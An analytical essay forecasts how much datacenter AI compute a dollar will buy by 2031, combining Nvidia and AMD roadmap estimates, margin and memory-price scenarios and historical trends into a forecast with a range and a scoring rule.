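The totals match despite a disagreement about prices. If chip area grows 1.3x a year and spending grows 1.1x, each dollar must buy 1.18x as much chip area every year, or 17 times as much after 17 years. But Nesov said in the same exchange that the cost per unit of area would probably not fall, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make. romeo later estimated that area per dollar would grow only 1.1x a year, or five times over the same period. Nesov also doubted that the world's supply of chips is a good indicator of what one company can afford.

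In a later comment, romeo turned the supply model into a forecast of price-performance:

growth in price-performance = growth in computing per unit of area × growth in area per dollar

With the number format held constant, computing per unit of area had grown about 1.35x a year. romeo attributed about 1.25x of that to denser transistors and 1.1x to better chip design, and expected the combined rate to be 1.25x a year through 2045 if nobody builds human-level AI before then. For area per dollar, romeo assumed that manufacturing would get 5% cheaper each year and that a fall in Nvidia's margin would bring a one-time gain of 4x. Spread over 20 years, the 4x gain equals 1.07x a year, so the forecast for computing per dollar is 1.25 × 1.05 × 1.07 = 1.41x a year.

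The reconstruction's match with the 1.4x trend depends on the 4x gain, which is much too large for a whole datacenter. With a more realistic gain of 1.5x, the forecast drops to 1.34x a year, and the total improvement after 20 years is less than 40% as large. The density figure is also uncertain, because romeo expected conventional methods to increase density by 1.1x to 1.2x a year, and the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 5.7 after 20 years. Since romeo already knew the trend when choosing the inputs, the match is weak evidence that the parts are right.

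### What a lower Nvidia margin is worth

The commenters also disagreed about how much cheaper datacenters would become if Nvidia lost its high profit margin. One expected unusually fast improvement before 2030, because research spending on AI chips would pay off and Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear. He estimated that lower margins would save 30–60% of the cost of a datacenter with Nvidia GPUs. This commenter was probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, because the comment discusses a two- to three-year lag between slower growth in compute and slower AI progress, and Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood refers back to that discussion.

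If a 30–60% saving arrived evenly over five years on top of the usual trend, price-performance would grow 1.5x to 1.7x a year instead of 1.4x. After that, growth would return to 1.4x. It is therefore useful to express a one-time saving as the number of years of ordinary progress it replaces. Removing a share s of the cost raises price-performance by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s), so:

years of progress = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(1.4)

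| Estimate | Share of cost removed | Gain in price-performance | Years of progress at 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| romeo's one-time gain | 75% | 4.0x | 4.1 |
| Nesov's upper limit, H100 system | 60% | 2.5x | 2.7 |
| Greenblatt's lower figure | 30% | 1.4x | 1.1 |
| $22 billion of Nvidia products in a $50 billion site, at a 75% margin | 33% | 1.5x | 1.2 |
| Bernstein, 2025 | 27% | 1.4x | 0.9 |
| Nesov's later estimate | 25% | 1.3x | 0.9 |
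| Nvidia's margin falls from 70% to 50% on a Vera Rubin site | 14% | 1.2x | 0.4 |

The estimates differ mainly in what they count as the total cost. A gain of 4x matches the markup on Nvidia's own products, which *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes as about four times cost, a gross margin of about 75%. Selling at cost would make those products about four times cheaper, but it would make a datacenter four times cheaper only if its owner bought everything from Nvidia.

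Nesov's 60% comes from the H100 system that cost about $49,000 per chip, of which servers made up $33,800. Nesov assumed for the sake of argument that 90% of the server price was profit. This is a deliberate overestimate, since the price also covers memory, processors and other parts. Removing that profit would save about $30,400, or 62% of the total. Nesov's published figure of 2.8 years lies between the results for 60% and 62%.

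For the estimate that Nvidia's margin makes up 25% of a site's cost, Nesov cited a SemiAnalysis figure of $22 billion of Nvidia GPU content per gigawatt. All the computing equipment cost $34 billion, and the buildings and infrastructure brought the total to about $50 billion. But at Nvidia's usual margin of 75%, its profit on $22 billion would be $16.5 billion, or 33% of the site's cost. The margin would have to be 57% for Nvidia's share to be 25%.

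An earlier calculation in *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* explains the lower figure. It applies a 70% margin to $20 billion of Nvidia servers, which gives $14 billion of profit per gigawatt. Over a five-year cloud contract, that is $2.8 billion a year, or about 25% of what the customer pays, which also covers electricity, maintenance and the cloud provider's profit. The same $14 billion is 31% of the $45 billion capital cost. Bernstein's 2025 estimate, reported in *Why Nvidia is worth 5 trillion* (2025), gives a slightly lower share. It puts GPUs at 39% of datacenter spending, and a 70% margin on that is 27%.

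For capital cost, removing all of Nvidia's profit would be equivalent to roughly one year of progress. The actual gain should be smaller, because Nvidia needs some margin to pay for research and any rival would charge one too. If the margin fell from 70% to 50%, the gain would be equivalent to about five months of progress.

Nvidia's reported margin has not begun to fall, and the latest figure is almost the same as the one Patel and colleagues gave a year earlier. But reported margins can leave out some of the savings that customers get. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers to invest in its largest customers rather than cut prices. They estimate that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware because it could threaten to buy TPUs, before it had used any.

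Companies that buy TPUs already get some of the gain that a lower Nvidia margin would bring. Patel and colleagues estimate that owning a TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less than owning a GB200, though its peak speed is about 10% lower, and that outside customers could pay up to 30% less. In tests published in September 2026, SemiAnalysis found that the TPU v7 gave up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when running AI models. A forecast that starts from TPU prices should not later add the full gain from a lower Nvidia margin.

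Whether a margin cut adds to the trend also depends on how margins changed over the years used to measure the trend. If margins rose, buyers received less than the full technical improvement, and a later cut would give them some of the rest. If margins fell, the trend already includes the effect of falling margins.

### If research spending stops growing

Benjamin Todd, who writes about forecasts of advanced AI, objected in a comment that flat spending on AI chips would also hold back chip research. He argued that chipmakers had kept up the rate of improvement only by spending exponentially more on research, so efficiency gains could drop to nearly zero once budgets levelled off. He conceded that phones and other products might bring in enough money to keep transistors improving.

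Nesov replied that using 1.4x as an anchor did not imply confidence in it, and that chip advances take many years to reach the market. Research that companies fund during the 2022 to 2030 boom could therefore still improve chips in the 2030s.

Todd and Greenblatt share the premise that research spending drives price-performance. Greenblatt used it to predict faster progress before 2030, and Todd used it to predict slower progress once spending stops growing. There is no sign of the faster progress yet. On Bernstein's cost figures, price-performance rose about 1.39x a year from the GB200 to Vera Rubin. That is close to the long-run rate for chips, even though spending had grown rapidly for several years. Because research takes so long to reach products, this is only weak evidence against the premise.

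Even if the premise is right, "nearly zero" is probably too pessimistic for the first decade. Suppose that chips become harder to improve as they get better, so that progress of 1.4x a year requires research budgets to grow 20% a year. Let g be the natural logarithm of 1.4 and s the natural logarithm of 1.2. If P is price-performance relative to its level when budgets stop growing, the rate of improvement falls as P rises:

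d(ln P)/dt = g ÷ P^(s ÷ g)

The solution is P = (1 + s × t)^(g ÷ s). Price-performance would rise 3.3x in five years and 6.8x in ten, compared with 5.4x and 29x on the old trend. After ten years, it would still be improving by 13% a year. The 20% is illustrative, and a higher figure would make the slowdown sharper. But a forecaster who expects flat spending should not use 1.4x a year as the central case for the following 20 years without evidence that research will continue to grow.

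### How firm the trend is

If a long-run rate cannot be built from the parts, it has to come from the historical trend, which does not show a single rate. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* updates a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and finds that computing per dollar improved almost without interruption from 1900 to 2023. The improvement continued through several changes of technology, from mechanical devices to integrated circuits. But the essay argues from the chart that a steady doubling time of two to three years is a poor guide to the future.

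Grace (2017), by contrast, found that progress in the price of computing looked slower than usual, and Cotra's 2020 report put the doubling time for the previous decade at three to four years. A four-year doubling time gives a 32-fold gain over 20 years, while 1.4x a year gives 840-fold, so forecasts that use only the trend can still differ by a factor of 26.

The record for whole datacenters is too short to show whether the long-run trend can be rebuilt from its parts. If the two system costs in Nesov's check are each wrong by 10%, in opposite directions, the yearly rate could be anywhere from 1.29x to 1.58x. After 20 years, forecasts at those two rates would differ by a factor of 55.

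The support for 1.4x therefore comes mostly from chips, and it applies to datacenters only if the other costs per unit of computing fall as fast. Nesov suggested they might, because the rest of the datacenter could keep improving in price-performance even if chips stopped. Advanced packaging, for example, puts more transistors in each package, which spreads the other costs over more computing.

Physical limits are another reason for doubt. The magazine Asterisk notes that, depending on the measure, Moore's law has either already stalled or will soon reach fundamental limits. Among the commenters, Nesov thought growth in transistors per chip had mostly stopped, while romeo thought growth in density had only slowed, by a factor of two at most. A limit on transistor size, like the one in Epoch AI's 2022 model, does not directly limit price-performance, because better designs and cheaper manufacturing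 can still lower the cost of each operation.

The cost of the facility provides a more useful test. Even if racks were free, price-performance would rise only 3.1-fold on Bernstein's Vera Rubin figures, so the remaining factor of at least 270 in the 840-fold gain would have to come from more computing per watt or cheaper buildings. If building costs per watt stayed the same, computing per watt would have to grow at least 1.32x a year for the whole 20 years. It grew about 1.45x a year from the GB200 to Vera Rubin, so the trend passes the test for now. If that growth fell well below 1.32x a year and stayed there, the forecaster would have reason to abandon the trend, even if total price-performance were still rising on schedule.

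### The version of the claim that survives

Nesov is right that a list of known improvements cannot give us the central growth rate for the 2040s. romeo's careful reconstruction matched the trend only with a margin gain that was far too large, and small changes to its other inputs changed the result severalfold. A rate from the historical record at least includes the effects of improvements nobody foresaw.

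The parts can still help with long-range forecasts. They show what must continue for the trend to hold, such as growth in research budgets and in computing per watt, and they set an upper limit on what a one-time saving can contribute. Nesov used them this way when estimating the value of Nvidia's margin.

A one-time saving matters less over a longer horizon. Based on the SemiAnalysis figures, removing all of Nvidia's profit would be worth about 1.2 years of progress. On a logarithmic scale, that is 40% of the improvement expected over three years but only 6% of the improvement expected over 20.

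## Making one forecast from both methods

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know how much computing a dollar will buy in an AI datacenter at the end of 2031. The evidence about components mostly runs out in 2027, while the trend leaves out what chipmakers have announced for the next two years. The forecaster can use components to estimate the starting level and the change over the first two years, then use the trend for the remaining three.

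The forecast is for a site with 1 GW of facility power, filled with the newest Nvidia rack that has shipped in volume for at least one full quarter. The newest rack is easier to identify five years later than an average over all sales. Total spending covers a wider mix of hardware. According to 东方财富网, Bernstein expects Rubin equipment to account for only 8.3 of the 35.5 GW of AI hardware shipped in 2026, and 12.1 of 43.3 GW in 2027.

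### The starting level

Bernstein's costs for a Vera Rubin site give 113 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Two other systems show how much this depends on the supplier.

AMD's Helios may be better value. TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* gives each GPU a speed of up to 40 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits. If that rating is dense and 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the speed, Bernstein's costs for a Helios site imply 126 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Bernstein prices the rack at $7.33 million, but *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5–5.5 million, which would raise the figure to about 155 billion. Google's TPU v7 has a peak speed of about 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip at 8 bits. Bernstein's costs imply only about 74 billion FLOP/s per dollar for it, because its peak speed per watt is much lower.

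The forecast keeps 113 billion because Nvidia sells most of the hardware and publishes the most detail. A forecaster who switched to Helios in 2031 would have to restart the forecast from the Helios figure, because otherwise the change of supplier could be mistaken for a year of progress.

### What the chipmakers have announced

Nvidia and AMD both plan new accelerators every year.

| Company | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
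|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
| AMD | MI455X | MI500 | MI600 |

In *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD promises yearly updates through 2030 but gives no peak speeds or prices for the MI500 and MI600. Bernstein's October comparison includes no successor to Google's TPU v7. Of the three companies, a forecaster can therefore attempt a calculation only for Nvidia, and even Nvidia's roadmap has no prices.

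Nvidia's announced speeds have been reliable. In March 2025 it said a Vera Rubin rack would do 3.6 exaFLOP/s at 4 bits and 1.2 at 8 bits, according to GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap*. The rack is now rated at 3.6 and 1.26, and it shipped in the half-year Nvidia had promised.

Dates for new rack designs are less certain. Nvidia planned to put 144 Rubin Ultra packages in a new rack called Kyber in 2027. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, a hard-to-manufacture circuit board has delayed the rack by a year. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that customers also rejected a stopgap design. Nvidia said in November that its roadmap was on track. Both accounts can be right if Rubin Ultra chips arrive in 2027 in the current type of rack.

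#### Rubin Ultra

A Rubin Ultra package holds four processor chips and 1 terabyte of HBM, compared with Rubin's two chips and 288 gigabytes, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. In 2025 Nvidia said a Kyber rack would perform 5 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits and draw 600 kilowatts, as Data Center Dynamics reported.

With Bernstein's allowances for cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt can power 1,304 of these racks. The next table assumes that the price per processor chip, the price per gigabyte of HBM, and all other costs per gigawatt stay the same. The last column shows the results if twice as many chips need twice as much power.

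| | Vera Rubin | Rubin Ultra at 600 kW per rack | Rubin Ultra if power doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOP/s per watt of facility power | 4.48 | 6.52 | 4.48 |
| GPUs without memory ($ billion) | 14.1 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| HBM ($ billion) | 2.5 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Everything else ($ billion) | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| **Site cost per gigawatt ($ billion)** | **39.5** | **49.9** | **41.3** |
| **Billion FLOP/s per dollar** | **113** | **131** | **108** |

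Doubling the speed of a package changes price-performance by between −4% and +15%, because the buyer also pays for the extra chips and memory. The 600-kilowatt figure is old and implies a large efficiency gain from what is mainly a packaging change, so the forecast uses a middle value of 1.05x. Nvidia may also ship Rubin Ultra with less memory, which would raise price-performance slightly.

#### Feynman

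Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes Feynman as a new architecture with stacked chips and custom HBM. Nvidia has not given its speed. The Next Platform expects at least eight processor chips per package, but also expects the next generation of manufacturing equipment to halve the maximum chip size, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. Eight chips of the new size would have the same area as four of the old, so we can't assume from the chip count that speed will double.

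The best available assumption is that Feynman will improve on Vera Rubin by 1.94x, as much as Vera Rubin improved on the GB200. Nvidia's schedule puts Feynman in 2028, but a launch late that year would not leave time for the required full quarter of volume shipments. With a 50% chance that Feynman qualifies by the end of 2028, the component forecast for that date is halfway between 1.94x and Rubin Ultra's 1.05x on a logarithmic scale, or 1.43x. Growth during 2028 is then 1.43 ÷ 1.05 = 1.36x.

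### Moving the weight to the trend

The trend rate is 1.4x a year, and a longer comparison in Epoch AI's data supports it. The GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its 2016 launch. If the GB300 is rated at 8 bits, the ratio is about 25, or 1.43x a year over nine years.

For each year, the forecaster combines the two growth factors using a weight w for the component forecast:

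combined growth = (component growth)^w × (trend growth)^(1 − w)

| Year | Component growth | Trend growth | Weight on components | Combined growth | Billion FLOP/s per dollar at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.05x | 1.40x | 80% | 1.11x | 126 |
| 2028 | 1.36x | 1.40x | 50% | 1.38x | 173 |
| 2029 | – | 1.40x | 0% | 1.40x | 243 |
| 2030 | – | 1.40x | 0% | 1.40x | 340 |
| 2031 | – | 1.40x | 0% | 1.40x | 476 |

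The weights and the 50% chance for Feynman are the author's judgement. There is no test of past datacenter forecasts from which to estimate them. The 80% is based on published specifications for 2027, and the 50% is based on a product that has a release date but no published speed. No data are available for the component column from 2029 onward.

The choice of weights has a limited effect on the forecast. Using only the trend for all five years would give 608 billion, and using only components for the first two years would give about 443 billion.

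The timing of Nvidia's architectures is also a reason to expect a result below the trend. The forecast starts just after a new architecture began shipping. If Nvidia launches one every two years, the next two will arrive in 2028 and 2030, and the newest product at the end of 2031 will be an update like Rubin Ultra. Two gains of 1.94x from the new architectures and one of 1.05x from the update multiply to 3.95x, which gives 447 billion. A smooth trend gives a higher figure because it includes half the gain from an architecture that would not have shipped by then.

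### One-time changes

The prices of memory and Nvidia's GPUs could change a great deal by 2031 without affecting the long-run rate of improvement. The forecaster treats each possible change as a shift in level, multiplies the logarithm of its effect by its probability, and adds the results. The effects below come from Bernstein's Vera Rubin costs, and the probabilities are again the author's judgement.

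| Change by 2031 | Effect on price-performance | Probability | Logarithm of effect × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and storage prices halve | 1.09x | 50% | +0.043 |
| Memory and storage prices double | 0.86x | 10% | −0.015 |
| Nvidia's margin falls from 70% to 50% | 1.17x | 30% | +0.046 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.074** |

The combined shift is e^0.074 = 1.08x, which raises the 2031 forecast from 476 to about 510 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

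Cheaper memory gets a higher probability than more expensive memory because the starting price comes from a shortage. Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, attributes rising prices for processors, memory, flash, switches and optical parts to demand exceeding supply. The same shortage supports Nvidia's margin, so memory prices and margins may well fall together. That would increase the spread of outcomes but not change the average shift.

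Nvidia's margin can fall without its prices falling. Nvidia expects its margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 and then recover to 72–73% in the following financial year, according to 刘蕊's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an account of its November earnings call. If prices stayed the same, a 9% rise in costs would lower the margin from 74.8% to 72.5%. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that financial year. Buyers could therefore pay more even as Nvidia's margin falls. The margin cut in the table belongs in the forecast only if the price of a GPU falls.

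### The range

The range around each year's forecast comes from Farmer and Lafond's error formula, corrected for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. The table uses the same inputs as before (yearly volatility of 0.25 and 15 years of data) and applies the one-time shift from 2029. Under this formula, one outcome in ten should fall below the low figure and one in ten above the high figure.

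| End of | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90 | 126 | 175 | 1.9 |
| 2028 | 97 | 173 | 310 | 3.2 |
| 2029 | 121 | 261 | 563 | 4.6 |
| 2030 | 144 | 366 | 928 | 6.4 |
| 2031 | 170 | 510 | 1,500 | 8.7 |

For 2031, the standard deviation in natural logarithms is 0.84. Multiplying it by 1.28, the value for an 80% range, gives 1.08, and e^1.08 = 2.95. The low figure is 510 divided by 2.95, and the high figure is 510 multiplied by 2.95. The range would be about 270 to 980 with a volatility of 0.15, and about 110 to 2,300 with a volatility of 0.35.

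The one-time changes should not widen the range further, because the volatility comes from the price histories of other technologies, which already include shortages and changes in margins. Uncertainty about the starting level matters little by 2031. An independent error of 15% in that level would raise the standard deviation only from 0.84 to 0.86.

### Checking the result against power

Price-performance equals FLOP/s per watt divided by dollars per watt, so a forecaster who assumes a cost per watt can calculate the energy efficiency that each case implies. Efficiency grew about 1.45x a year from the GB200 to Vera Rubin, reaching 4.48 trillion FLOP/s per watt of facility power.

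| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billion FLOP/s per dollar | 170 | 510 | 1,500 |
| Assumed change in cost per watt | +8% a year | +4% a year | Cheaper memory and a lower margin |
| Cost per watt in 2031 | $58 | $48 | $31 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per watt needed | 9.9 | 24.5 | 46 |
| Growth in efficiency needed per year | 1.17x | 1.41x | 1.59x |

The low case is easy to imagine. One more generation like the last would raise efficiency to 9.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt, so the low case requires a steady rise in costs and little progress beyond Feynman.

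The middle case requires efficiency to grow slightly more slowly than it has recently. A 600-kilowatt rack would then run at about 19 exaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, almost four times the speed Nvidia announced for Rubin Ultra. That is a demanding target, but three to four years of improvement at 1.4x a year would roughly reach it.

The high case is harder to defend. It would require efficiency to grow 1.59x a year for five years, even if memory prices halve and Nvidia's margin falls to 50%. Shorter number formats cannot contribute to that growth, because the measure fixes the format at 8 bits. If efficiency grew 1.5x a year, the same low costs would give about 1,100 billion.

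A compromise is to set the high case at 1,300 billion, halfway between 1,100 and 1,500 billion on a logarithmic scale. The forecast could be capped at 1,100 billion instead, but climate modellers who put similar limits on solar power were badly wrong. The compromise is also the author's judgement, and it leads to the final forecast.

| Case for the end of 2031 | Billion FLOP/s per 2026 dollar | Gain on 2026 | Growth per year |
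|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10% chance of a lower result) | 170 | 1.5x | 1.08x |
| Middle | 510 | 4.5x | 1.35x |
| High (10% chance of a higher result) | 1,300 | 11.5x | 1.63x |

In the middle case, $10 billion would buy about 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s of capacity at the end of 2031, compared with 1.1 × 10^21 in 2026.

### Signs of a bad forecast

Dividing a cost estimate into many line items can make its error range too narrow. If a site's cost is split into ten equal items, each with an error of 20%, the error in the total is only about 6% when the errors are independent. But if one shortage drives all ten prices, the error in the total is still 20%. A forecaster who assumes independence can reduce the calculated error by splitting the items further, without adding any information. Bernstein revised its Vera Rubin estimate within four months by an amount closer to 20% than to 6%.

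Extending the trend from one product cycle, the doubling between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, would give about 3,600 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2031. Reaching that figure at the Vera Rubin site's cost per watt would require efficiency to double every year. Extending the 6% growth of the preceding 18 months would give only 151 billion, below the low case.

Chipmakers increasingly describe new products by the tokens they produce, and a forecast that switches to this measure partway through would overstate the gain. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the Vera Rubin rack produces tokens at about one-tenth of the GB200's cost. The gain in FLOP/s per dollar is 1.94x, so switching measures in 2026 would add a false jump of about fivefold. *AMD Instinct und Helios* (Günsch) reports AMD's claim that the MI500 will produce more than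 2,000 times as many tokens per second as its 2023 MI300X. That is 6.7x a year over four years, far faster than the growth in any series of peak speed per dollar.

Comparisons can also differ in which price they use. AMD claims that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, based on AMD's own performance estimates and a projection of hourly GPU prices, not the purchase price of a rack.

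A fixed measure can also mislead if the product changes in ways the measure doesn't capture. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) describes AMD's new MI450X, which has less memory than the MI455X but keeps the Helios rack's throughput. If the MI450X is cheaper, FLOP/s per dollar will rise, but a buyer who needs the memory will gain nothing. The forecaster should therefore record HBM per dollar alongside FLOP/s per dollar.

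A forecaster can count a fall in Nvidia's margin twice. For example, a forecaster who expects competition for Nvidia might raise the growth rate from 1.4x to 1.5x a year and also multiply by the full 1.17x for a lower margin. The higher rate alone raises the 2031 forecast by 41%, and the two together raise it by 65%. The same mistake occurs when a forecaster lowers GPU prices in the component forecast for 2028 to reflect a lower margin and then enters the margin cut again as a shift.

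### Recording and scoring the forecast

A useful record lets someone else calculate the outcome in 2031 without asking the forecaster what the question meant. For this forecast, it should specify:

- the date of the forecast, 5 December 2026, and the date it is about, 31 December 2031
- the rack: Nvidia's newest with a full quarter of volume shipments
- the speed: Nvidia's dense 8-bit rating
- the cost: Bernstein's latest estimate for a whole site per gigawatt of facility power, including the same items as in October 2026
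- the price adjustment: US consumer prices, to convert the cost to 2026 dollars
- a substitute for each source, in case Nvidia stops publishing 8-bit ratings or Bernstein stops publishing its model
- the low, middle and high values, and every weight and probability behind them

The adjustment for inflation is easy to forget. At 2.5% annual inflation, a cost in 2031 dollars would be 13% higher than the same cost in 2026 dollars.

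A good scoring rule rewards both an accurate middle value and an honest range. Quantile loss, a standard rule for forecasts of this kind, does so by penalising errors unequally. Let x be the logarithm of a forecast value, y the logarithm of the outcome, and q the stated chance of an outcome below the forecast (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 here). The loss is:

q × (y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast value

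(1 − q) × (x − y) if the outcome is below it

The forecaster adds the losses for the three values, and a lower total is better. An outcome above the high value adds nine times as much to that value's loss per unit of error as an outcome below it, so a range that is too narrow produces a large loss when the outcome falls outside it. A range that is too wide also raises the total, because its ends are far from the outcome.

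The total is easier to interpret when compared with the forecast from the trend alone, which is 206, 608 and 1,792 billion with the same error formula.

| Outcome in 2031 (billion FLOP/s per dollar) | Loss, combined forecast | Loss, trend alone |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 700 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The combined forecast would be more accurate than the trend if progress turned out slow, but less accurate if progress kept its past pace. One result could not show which method is better, because the accuracy of a single five-year forecast depends mostly on luck. Scoring the forecasts for 2027 through 2030 as well would provide more evidence, though a shock in 2027 would affect all the later results.

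The record should also include the middle case's 24.5 trillion FLOP/s per watt and $48 per watt, so that each can be scored separately. Otherwise, the overall forecast could look right only because two errors cancelled out, for example if efficiency and cost per watt both rose far more than expected.

### When to update

Over the next two years, news about Feynman would change the forecast more than any other news. With the weights unchanged, the middle case for 2031 would fall from 510 billion to about 440 billion if Feynman were confirmed to miss the 2028 cutoff, and rise to about 600 billion if it were confirmed to arrive in time and match the last generation's gain. A published speed and power rating would also justify giving the component forecast more weight for 2028.

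The forecaster needs Rubin Ultra's final power per rack and amount of memory to replace the 1.05x. Supply contracts for 2028 memory, which may be known by late 2027, would replace part of the guess about memory prices. A cut in Nvidia's GPU prices should move the margin's probability towards 100%, but a fall in its reported margin should not.

Changing the growth rate requires stronger evidence. Epoch AI's chip series ends in 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. The first quarters with Vera Rubin will probably show a jump like the one Blackwell caused, so the forecaster should wait until Vera Rubin accounts for most of Nvidia's sales, then measure growth from the same point in the Blackwell cycle. If efficiency gains from Vera Rubin to Feynman fall well below the 1.41x a year required in the middle case, the forecaster should lower the rate for later years,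 even if cheaper memory or a price cut has kept price-performance on schedule.
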